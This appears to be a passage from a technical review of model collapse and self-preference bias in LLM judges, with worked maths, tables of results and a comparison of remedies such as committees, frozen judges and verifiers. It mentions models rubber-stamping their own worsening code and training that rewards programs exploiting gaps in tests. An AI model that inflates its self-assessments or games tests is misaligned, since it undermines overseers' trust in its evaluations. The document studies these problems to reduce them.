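Adding model output can make a model worse even when the error stays bounded. In the regression example, a developer who stopped after the first model would have less error than one who kept adding model output, and one who added new real data would reduce the error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier evidence that accumulation leads to a worse final model than real data alone. In image models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Generated faces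 still varied in gender, but details such as glasses mostly disappeared.

The proof also assumes that each generation's noise is random, so that errors in different directions partly cancel, but a low temperature pushes in the same direction every time. In the 60/40 example, adding five batches written at temperature 0.7 to the original data gives a split of 67/33, much better than 92/8. But the split keeps drifting and approaches 100/0 with enough batches. The language experiments covered only a few generations of accumulation, so they could easily have missed a drift this slow.

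### Why researchers disagree about whether collapse has happened

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some define it as a rise in average error on real data, but differ on whether the rise must be catastrophic, unlimited or of any size. Others define it by the content of the output, such as a loss of variety, missing rare cases or invented material. Another is based on how much a model gains from additional data.

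These differences can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

A single paper can also mix definitions of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the width shrinks to zero and the curve's expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders, not because the curve narrows. With 100 samples per generation, the expected squared shift of the centre after 100 generations equals the original variance.

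Dohmatob and colleagues, who first worked out the regression result for replaced data, define collapse as a change in a scaling law, the rule that relates the amount of training data to the error. By this definition, a model could improve with every generation and still have collapsed, if it improved more slowly than it would have on human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise this work as showing that no amount of machine text that lacks the rare parts of human text can restore the original rate of improvement, but enough real data can.

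Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data. Developers have usually added to their data instead. Meta, for example, trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can avoid catastrophic collapse with ordinary practices, but consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

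This objection to the replacement experiments is convincing, although it isn't fully independent of the work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since Schaeffer is an author of both papers. It is weaker for new subjects, because an archive of human text from 2022 contains nothing about events in 2026. If models write most of the text about an event from the start, there is no earlier human record to keep.

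In more recent theory, too, whether models collapse depends on the conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on machine-written data without collapsing, provided that everything it learns traces back to stable sources. Earlier studies cited in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse.

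### How much human data is enough

Two recent analyses seem to disagree about how much outside data is needed to prevent collapse because they address different questions. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) finds that a single outside data point can be enough, while Marchi and colleagues conclude that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied.

Jangjoo and colleagues (*Physical Review Letters*, May 2026) analysed exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes coin flips and bell curves. In each round, they fit a model to samples of its own output, with or without samples from outside. With standard fitting and no outside samples, the model always ends up repeating itself. In several examples, adding one outside sample per round was enough to prevent this, even when the model's own samples were very numerous. Popular accounts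 of "a single data point" can easily obscure the need for an outside sample in every round.

Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't mean staying accurate. Take a coin that really lands heads a share q of the time. Their formula implies that the model's estimate of q never settles, and varies around the true value with a standard deviation of

√(q(1 − q)/(2m + 1))

If q is 0.6 and there is one real flip per round, this is 0.28, so the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.9. With 100 real flips per round, it falls to 0.035. Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, a built-in assumption about which models are likely, can also prevent collapse in some cases, but the result then reflects the assumption more than the data. They acknowledge that large neural networks work under very different conditions. Live Science's report on the study, *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*,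 notes that model collapse has not yet happened to an AI system in actual use.

Marchi and colleagues study a collection that grows by μ new human items for every new machine-written one. They allow for temperature, so their equations also apply to the two phrasings. If models write at 0.7, the share of the common phrasing settles at the value of p that satisfies

p = (τ(p) + 0.6μ) / (1 + μ)

where τ(p) is the share the model produces after the temperature adjustment.

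| Human share of new data | Final split |
|---|---|
| 0% | Approaches 100/0 |
| 10% | 94/6 |
| 20% | 87/13 |
| 50% | 66/34 |
| 80% | 61/39 |

Human data limits the drift but doesn't remove it. In this example, sampling at temperature 1 would remove the drift without any new human data.

The theorem by Marchi and colleagues gives a sufficient ratio of human to machine-written data, not the smallest one that would work. For the two phrasings, it requires about 18 human items for every machine-written one, although the table shows that far less human data prevents a complete takeover. For n possible outputs, they suggest a ratio that grows slightly faster than n^2.5, compared with n in the earlier analysis. With only 1,000 possible outputs, n^2.5 is about 32 million. No developer could meet that requirement, so the theorem is more useful as a warning about the earlier mathematics than as a guide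 to preparing data.

The way a developer uses the data matters too. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, assume that nobody can tell which items a model wrote. A share α of each round's data comes from the latest model, and the learner estimates an average from everything collected so far. If α is below one half, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, as it would with purely real data. Above one half, it falls in proportion to

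1/t^(2(1 − α))

At α = 0.9, halving the variance takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data. At α = 1, the variance rises towards a limit of π²/6 times its starting value, as in the regression example. Using only the first round would then give a lower variance than using them all.

Classification can fail more severely. The standard method picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data so far. If an earlier model mislabelled some kind of item and more than half the new labels come from models that repeat the mistake, the best-fitting rule may repeat it too. Amin and colleagues prove that the error can then stop falling, no matter how much data is added. They also prove that other methods can learn the right rule at any α below 1, but the proof sets no limit on the computing power these methods use, so it shows only that the task is possible.

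### Early signs

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a similar pattern across several kinds of model. Output becomes less varied, rare cases appear less often, and performance on practical tasks gradually declines. A developer who watches only task performance may therefore notice the problem late.

Average perplexity can also miss this damage. Suppose rare facts make up 1% of human text, and repeated training cuts their total probability to a tenth. If nothing else changes, the model's perplexity on human text rises by only about 1.4%. A separate test set of rare facts would show the tenfold drop. Developers could also watch for a growing likelihood gap at a fixed temperature.

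None of these signs is specific to collapse, because a single round of ordinary post-training also reduces variety and widens the gap. A fair comparison would need a second model trained the same way but on human data.

### What a biased judge adds

None of the losses so far requires a model to prefer its own text. A judge can add to them by deciding which text the next generation learns from. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, express this as a change in probabilities. If a model writes text y with probability p(y) and a reviewer accepts it with probability r(y), the accepted text has the distribution

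q(y) = p(y)·r(y) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. With unlimited samples and the same reviewer each time, k rounds give each text a probability proportional to p(y)·r(y)ᵏ.

As in self-refinement, overrating cancels out when it is equal for every output. Song and colleagues prove that if r(y) is the same for everything the model writes, training with the judge is the same as training without one. Equal leniency therefore doesn't speed up collapse, but it removes any protection a good reviewer would have given.

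A preference for the most predictable text is more harmful. Suppose a judge accepts a common phrasing 60% of the time and an equally good but less common one 50% of the time. Each round of training on the accepted text multiplies the odds of the common phrasing by 1.2. If the common phrasing starts with a 60% share of the output, its share rises to 79% after five rounds and 98% after 20, even at temperature 1.

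The same process improves a model when the selection is good. If reviewers accept correct answers twice as often as wrong ones, five rounds multiply the odds of a correct answer by 32. According to Song and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeatedly retraining a model on output selected by a reward model works like training it to maximise that reward. The result is only as good as the reward, and repeated selection also removes acceptable answers that score slightly lower.

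The causes of narrowing respond differently to the usual remedies.

| Cause | Direction of the change | Effect of larger samples | Effect of keeping old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling | None on average | Slow the loss | Limits the error |
| Low-temperature decoding | Towards common text | None | Slows the drift |
| Biased selection | Towards text the judge favours | None | Slows the drift |

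### Code models that review their own output

Song and colleagues tested whether self-review makes the loop worse. They used four small code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on those.

Some filters were independent of the model. One checked whether the code compiled, and another rejected short or repetitive programs. In self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter it scored best, based on either low perplexity or how much more likely it was to describe the code as "good" than "bad".

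The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each model, the last two columns show results for the independent filter and the self-review method with the best final HumanEval+ score.

| Model and benchmark | Start | No review | Independent filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
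| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

Every model got much worse under every method, including the one without review, so self-preference can't be the main cause. Training for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs in each round may have contributed, because a model can overfit to so few examples.

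Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but their scores don't show that self-review was worse than the outside checks they used. Self-review scored highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, while no review scored highest on MBPP+ for two. Many of the differences are also small. On HumanEval+, SantaCoder's advantage from self-review over no review amounts to five problems out of 164.

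The methods also differed in how strictly they selected programs. Self-review kept the top quarter of a large pool, while the independent filters accepted programs until they had 5,000. A compiler checks little more than whether code is properly formed. In the fifth round with Qwen, 90% of the programs that passed this check ran successfully, compared with 32% of those chosen by self-review and 33% with no review. But the model trained on the compiled programs still solved far fewer problems than at the start, because a program can run without doing what the task requires.

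The researchers describe one form of self-review as a rubber stamp, in which the model scored its own code higher as the code got worse. That may well have happened, but the filter always kept the top-scoring 25% of programs, so higher scores alone could not let more bad code through. Self-review would have done extra damage only if the model also ranked bad programs above good ones. Checking this would require comparing the model's ranking with test results in each round.

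Adding a small amount of outside data did not prevent the decline either. In a separate experiment, the final score was 25% of the starting score when the researchers trained only on generated programs that ran successfully, 18% when they replaced 5% of those programs with fresh, verified code, and 36% when they used no filter or fresh code. These results are too erratic to establish how much outside code a developer needs, but they are a reason not to rely on a single outside sample, which is enough in the coin example.

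## Designs that reduce or correct for self-preference

Developers can counter self-preference by changing the score, the judge, the training reward, or the training data. No design tested so far addresses every cause. For example, correcting scores for predictable wording does not help a judge that lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake, and the judges on a committee can all make the same mistake.

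### Correcting the score

If a judge overrates likely text, examples of that error in its prompt might help. Ohi and colleagues chose eight texts on which the judge's errors had followed this pattern most closely, and put them in the prompt with their human scores. To find them, they took each text's log-likelihood, L, and the judge's error, E (its score minus the human score). They rescaled both to an average of zero and a range from −1 to 1, then picked the texts with the highest

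|L + E|

A likely text (L = 0.6) that the judge overrated (E = 0.5) gets 1.1, and so does an unlikely text (L = −0.6) that it underrated (E = −0.5). A likely text that it underrated (L = 0.6, E = −0.5) gets 0.1. The comparison prompt also contained eight scored texts, but they were chosen at random, so any difference comes from the choice of examples.

| Judge and task | Likelihood bias, random examples | Likelihood bias, chosen examples | Correlation with human scores, random | Correlation with human scores, chosen |
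|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, descriptions of data | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, descriptions of data | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B, grammatical corrections | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, grammatical corrections | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The bias almost disappeared in one of four cases. GPT-3.5 kept most of its bias, perhaps because the researchers had to choose its examples using Llama's likelihoods. Many of the changes were not statistically significant, including the overall changes on grammatical corrections. The method also needs human scores, and its longer prompt makes long texts awkward to judge. Neither judge had written the texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would also reduce self-preference.

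Another approach is to estimate how much of a score comes from an answer's polish and subtract it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, use the formula

corrected score = S − α·Q

where S is the original score, Q measures superficial quality such as fluency, and α sets the strength of the correction. In one version, S is the answer's log-probability under text-davinci-003, a model tuned to follow instructions, and Q is its log-probability under a related pretrained model. An answer that both models find likely may simply be fluent, while one that only the tuned model finds likely probably follows the instruction. In another version, GPT-4 supplies both numbers in response to different prompts.

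They also retrained a small judge, Vicuna-7B, on contrasting examples. For each instruction, they found a similar one with a different meaning and used the good answer to the second as the wrong answer to the first. Because the wrong answer was also well written, the judge could no longer succeed by picking whichever answer was well written.

The table gives accuracy on LLMBar, where the judge has to choose the answer that follows the instruction. In four of its five sets, the wrong answer tends to look better than it is. The last column shows the one set of those four in which GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers.

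| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs, average of four sets | Misleading answers by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 70.0% | 43.6% | 48.9% |
| With pretrained likelihood subtracted | 71.5% | 65.9% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4 | 88.0% | 59.4% | 79.8% |
| With its rating of superficial quality subtracted | 83.5% | 66.4% | 84.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, ordinary judge training | 71.5% | 31.8% | 48.9% |
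| Vicuna-7B, with contrasting examples | 69.0% | 54.2% | 39.4% |

Subtracting the pretrained model's likelihood helped a great deal and did not lower accuracy on ordinary pairs. The correction to GPT-4 was less effective and lowered accuracy on those pairs by 4.5 points. It probably reduces GPT-4's preference for polished writing in general, because GPT-4 improved by only 4 points on misleading answers by GPT-4, compared with 7 to 9 on the other three sets. Zhou and colleagues instead regard the 4-point improvement as a sign that GPT-4's self-preference fell. Contrastive training made Vicuna worse at rejecting GPT-4's misleading answers. Both calibration methods also lost accuracy when α rose above about 0.8, because people value fluency and detail too, and a judge that ignores those qualities misjudges answers that people prefer for them.

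Wataoka and colleagues propose a more selective correction, giving a judge less weight when a text is very predictable to it. Suppose three judges score an answer 9, 6 and 6, and the answer is unusually predictable to the first. Halving that judge's weight lowers the average from 7 to 6.6. The proposal seems to be untested, and two earlier results suggest that it would have limits. Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference on code among the outputs that were most predictable to the judges, so predictability can't be the only cause. Also, the same texts tend to be predictable to different language models, so the method might lower the weight of every judge on the panel at once.

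### Changing the judge

A committee of judge models can outvote a member that favours its own text. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different model families, then recalculated their ratio of false-pass rates using the committee's verdicts. A ratio of 1 means that a model's failures pass as often as those of unrelated models.

| Author of the output | LiveCodeBench, judging itself | LiveCodeBench, committee | IFEval, judging itself | IFEval, committee |
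|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

On code, the committee significantly reduced the ratio for every author except Qwen. On IFEval, none of the changes was significant.

GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 may exaggerate the practical problem. Suppose a judge passes 38% of its own failed outputs, while four other judges each pass 10% of them and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of the five would pass about 2.2%, compared with 0.9% if the first judge also passed only 10%. The ratio between those two rates is still 2.6, but the unfair advantage falls from 28 percentage points to 1.4.

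However, real judges don't make independent mistakes, and voting can't remove an error that most of the judges share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 models had failed, where any "pass" is an error. The five judges tended to pass the same failures, with agreement of 0.15 on code and 0.31 on IFEval, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best choice of committee members is less clear than Pombal and colleagues suggest. They analysed 2,497 possible committees and concluded that accurate judges contribute most to reducing the bias. But they averaged the members' individual ratios and never calculated a ratio for the committee's vote. They also found that committees with more accurate members had higher average ratios, which is unsurprising because GPT-5 was both the most accurate judge of code and the one with the highest ratio.

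A committee that includes models from the author's own family can also hide the bias it is supposed to measure. On HealthBench, where the committee's vote served as the standard, GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.00, which suggested no bias. The ratio rose to 1.26 when the researchers left its family out of the vote.

Giving a single judge more time to reason didn't help. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.56 at low effort and 1.63 at high. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

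Hiding the author's name takes far fewer resources than using a committee, but it removes only the effect of the name. When Ansari and colleagues had models rank medical answers, hiding the names made almost no difference because the wording and content stayed the same. Moving a review to a fresh session has a similar limit, since the same model with the same knowledge still reviews the text.

Activation steering shifts the judge's internal activations away from those in cases where it wrongly favours its own answer and towards those in cases where it judges fairly. Tsui used a similar method to make a model correct its own errors. In an earlier paper, *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues found that steering greatly reduced unjustified votes for the judge's own answers but was unreliable when those answers deserved to win. Their later work suggests a possible reason.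 Much apparent self-preference is ordinary poor judging, so a steering direction calculated from such cases may reflect both self-preference and poor judging. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

A simpler option is to break the judgment into parts. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on more criteria won overall. This is meant to reduce the influence of any one appealing feature, such as a familiar layout.

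To measure the effect, they first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 requests. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Self-preference is

β = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times − baseline

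The baseline is how often the judge chose a particular answer both times when other models had written both answers. β is the rate at which the judge chose its own answer minus this baseline. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest β, at −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

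Subtracting the baseline can't fully remove general preferences for a style, though Yang and colleagues believe it does. A judge that favours the style it writes in will still choose its own answers more often than an average answer by another model. The baseline mainly corrects for how often the judge's choice changes when the answers swap places. The answers in each pair may also differ in quality, since GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54, twice the permitted gap.

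Splitting the judgment into five separate choices reduced β by an average of 31.5% in four models with high self-preference. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The judges still identified clearly better answers about as well as before. Asking them to reason before choosing sometimes increased the bias slightly. The paper describes the original procedure both as a direct choice between the answers and as a separate score for each, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from using five choices. Still, the method needs only a new prompt, so a developer can easily test it.

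### Changing the reward

When a judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, the effects of a small bias can build up over many updates. If the judge is also the model being trained, the bias itself can change as training continues. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge prevents the bias from changing.

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen judge on medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. The judge checks whether a response meets each of several written criteria. The method then uses gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict, and divides the reward among the tokens in proportion. Training with a frozen copy of itself as the judge raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HealthBench from 32.2 to 44.5, compared with 45.9 when the much larger Qwen3-30B was the judge. A Mistral model not used in the training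 also scored the self-judged version higher than the original, at 36.4 against 28.1.

The main experiments don't include a judge that changes during training, so they can't measure how much freezing the judge helped. The datasets also supplied the criteria, giving the model outside guidance that many self-judging systems lack. And a frozen judge keeps its initial bias, so repeated rounds of training can still push the model towards text the judge favours.

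#### Several models instead of one

Majority-vote rewards have no separate judge to freeze, and they can fail because a model rewards its own confident mistakes. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, reduce this risk by combining the votes of two models. They also measure three kinds of reward error. If r is the reward a response receives, r* is the correct reward and r̃ is the reward based only on the votes of the model that wrote it, then

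noise = average of |r − r*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

skew = (credit wrongly withheld / credit wrongly given) − (right answers / wrong answers)

If five of ten responses share a wrong answer, three are right and two give another wrong answer, a majority vote rewards only the first five. Eight of the ten rewards are then wrong, so the noise is 0.8. Coupling is 1, the maximum, because the reward depends entirely on one model's answers. Rewarding each response by its answer's share of the votes (0.5, 0.3 or 0.2) reduces the noise to 0.5, but coupling stays at 1.

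Skew shows whether the reward's errors favour wrong answers. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are right, and the reward wrongly gives credit to 20 wrong ones and withholds it from 10 right ones. Skew is the ratio of wrongly withheld to wrongly given credit, minus the ratio of right to wrong responses, which here is 10/20 − 60/40, or −1. If errors had affected right and wrong responses at the same rate, skew would be zero. In arithmetic experiments, Tan and colleagues varied the skew while holding the noise fixed, and found that wrongly giving credit did more harm than wrongly withholding it.

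The RLER method trains two versions of the same model on different questions and pools their answers. When the models disagree, it gives the majority answer less than full credit and the alternatives some credit. For example, if one model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 20%, and the other gives them 30% and 60%, the combined shares are 50% and 40%. In a simplified version of the calculation, the wrong answer receives 0.75 and the right one 0.20. The first model's majority vote alone would have given them 1 and 0. After training, the method merges the two models into one, so running the result takes no more compute than running a single model.

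The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| A language model's verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method tested | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two models (RLER) | 37.5% | 52.8% |
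| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Tan and colleagues report a 6.2% relative improvement over the best earlier method, or 2.2 points. RLER closed most of the gap to training on true answers, but the trained model was slightly less likely than the original to find a right answer in eight attempts. Two versions of one model also share most of their knowledge, and the method cannot correct a mistake they agree on.

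#### A bonus for rare answers

One way to keep right answers from disappearing is to pay a bonus for uncommon ones. In Hwang and Hwang (2026), *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, a response receives its majority-vote reward plus

c·log(G/N)

where G is the number of responses to the question, N is how many of them give the same answer, and c sets the size of the bonus.

The required size of c depends on when the developer adds the bonus. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses agree. The vote gives the majority answer 1 more than the rare answer, while the bonus gives the rare answer c·(log 8 − log(8/7)), or 1.95c, more than the majority answer. If the developer adds the bonus before the division, the rare answer gets the higher total reward when c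 is above 1/1.95, or 0.51. If the developer adds it afterwards, c must be above 1.55, because dividing the vote by its standard deviation of 0.33 increases the majority's lead to 3.02. The threshold is slightly lower, about 1.4, for a model that has not yet settled on one answer. The bonus can therefore work in either position, but a value of c that works before the division may have almost no effect after it.

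Hwang and Hwang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they measured had collapsed, meaning at least 95% of the sampled answers to each were the same. Adding a bonus of c = 0.6 before the division reduced the share of collapsed problems to between 0% and 2%, while adding it afterwards left the share at 62% to 77%.

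| Model | One answer is right | At least one of 32 is right | Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority-vote training | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| With the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers available, but removed almost all the improvement in single answers. Even when a separate model chose among 32 answers, models from both forms of training did worse than the original model. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model trained on one question, that a bonus treating all answers alike can't change which answer is most probable. Such a bonus can keep the right answer available, but only outside information can make that answer the most probable.

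#### Using confidence more selectively

Training on average self-certainty can also fail because the average doesn't show where a model is uncertain. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on validation problems fell from 73% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while its average self-certainty kept rising. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward a response only if the model is more confident across most of its tokens.

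Their method, SIF, sorts the self-certainty values of a response's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them in ten groups spread across the ranking. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten groups. A response earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. SIF leaves out very short responses and skips a question when all the remaining responses get the same reward.

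The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. SIF's figures come from the end of training, while the other trained models' figures come from whichever checkpoint did best on validation problems.

| Model | Untrained | Average self-certainty | SIF | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
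| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

SIF clearly outperforms average self-certainty and delays the decline. Surprisingly, it also beats training on true answers for both Qwen models, even though its reward contains no information about which answers are right. Some of the gain may come from a change in how the models write, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The responses that SIF kept for training were only 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full set. Lu and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to larger ones.

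#### External verifiers

An external verifier, such as a software test or a proof checker, keeps a model from rewarding its own beliefs. A program that gives the wrong output fails the test however predictable its code is, and even if every available judge would have approved it. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, rewards based on true answers gave the highest average accuracy. They were also the only rewards that raised the model's chance of finding a right answer in eight attempts, though by only 0.7 points.

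Verifiers work only where someone can state in advance what counts as correct and a program can check it. They can't decide whether a story is moving or advice is wise. Even for code, a verifier checks only what its tests cover, and training can reward programs that exploit gaps in those tests. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the intended question. Developers who combine a verifier with a judge therefore still have to deal with self-preference in what the judge decides.

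### Changing the data

Checks can also take place before training, when a developer decides which model-written texts to keep. If a share a of them is correct, and a verifier accepts a share t of the correct texts and f of the incorrect ones, the correct share of the accepted texts is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

If 40% of the texts are correct, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct texts and 10% of incorrect ones raises the correct share to 86%. A lenient self-review that accepts 95% of correct texts and 80% of incorrect ones raises it only to 44%. A verifier can make mistakes, but it has to reject incorrect text much more often than correct text. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in experiments on calculating eigenvalues and summarising news. Verification does not prevent the loss of variety, however, because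 correct texts can all be alike.

Another option is to remove machine-written text with a detector, but how well this works depends heavily on how the text was produced. In *ARB*, the detector Binoculars caught 93.5% of the text that models wrote from scratch, at a 1% false-positive rate. At that accuracy, filtering a collection that is half human-written would leave one that is about 94% human. Binoculars caught less than a third of human abstracts that models had rewritten, so if the machine text were of that kind, the human share would rise only to about 60% at best.

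Filtering can also distort the human text. For example, a detector that wrongly flags predictable writing would remove more essays by non-native English writers. Reweighting keeps suspicious text but makes it count for less in training. In *Machine-generated Text Detection Prevents Language Model Collapse* (2025), Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos reweighted text using a trained detector, which prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Because detectors classify text only by its origin, they may remove accurate machine text and keep human errors. They also can't replace human text that is missing from the collection, so keeping the original data still matters.

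### The designs compared

| Design | Point of action | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of likelihood bias in the prompt | Score | Bias nearly gone in one of four tests, slightly lower in the others | Needs human scores; not tested on judges' own text |
| Subtracting superficial quality | Score | Large gains on misleading answers; GPT-4 lost 4.5 points on ordinary ones | Can remove qualities that people value |
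| Training a judge on contrasting examples | Score | Misleading pairs: 32% to 54% accuracy | Worse on misleading answers by GPT-4 |
| Less weight for very predictable text | Score | Apparently untested | Judges may all find the same text predictable |
| Committee from several families | Judge | GPT-5's ratio on code fell from 20.15 to 4.18; no clear change on IFEval | Shared errors |
| Hiding the author's name | Judge | Almost no effect on medical rankings | Wording and content stay the same |
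| Activation steering | Judge | Large reduction in unjustified votes | Unreliable when the judge's own answer is better |
| Separate choices on five qualities | Judge | Average reduction of 31.5% in four models, mostly in one | Family preference and general taste remain |
| Frozen judge | Reward | Nearly matched larger outside judges | Keeps its original bias; no comparison with an updated judge |
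| Two models voting together | Reward | 37.5% accuracy, against 38.9% with true answers | Mistakes that both models make |
| Bonus for rare answers | Reward | Prevented collapse on nearly all problems measured | Lower accuracy for single answers; can't correct a wrong majority |
| Selective use of confidence | Reward | Better than average self-certainty on three small models | Doesn't check correctness |
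| External verifier | Reward or data | Highest average accuracy in the six-benchmark comparison | Only for checkable tasks, and only as good as its tests |
| Detector-based filtering or reweighting | Data | Prevented collapse in small models | Misses rewritten text and may remove predictable human writing |
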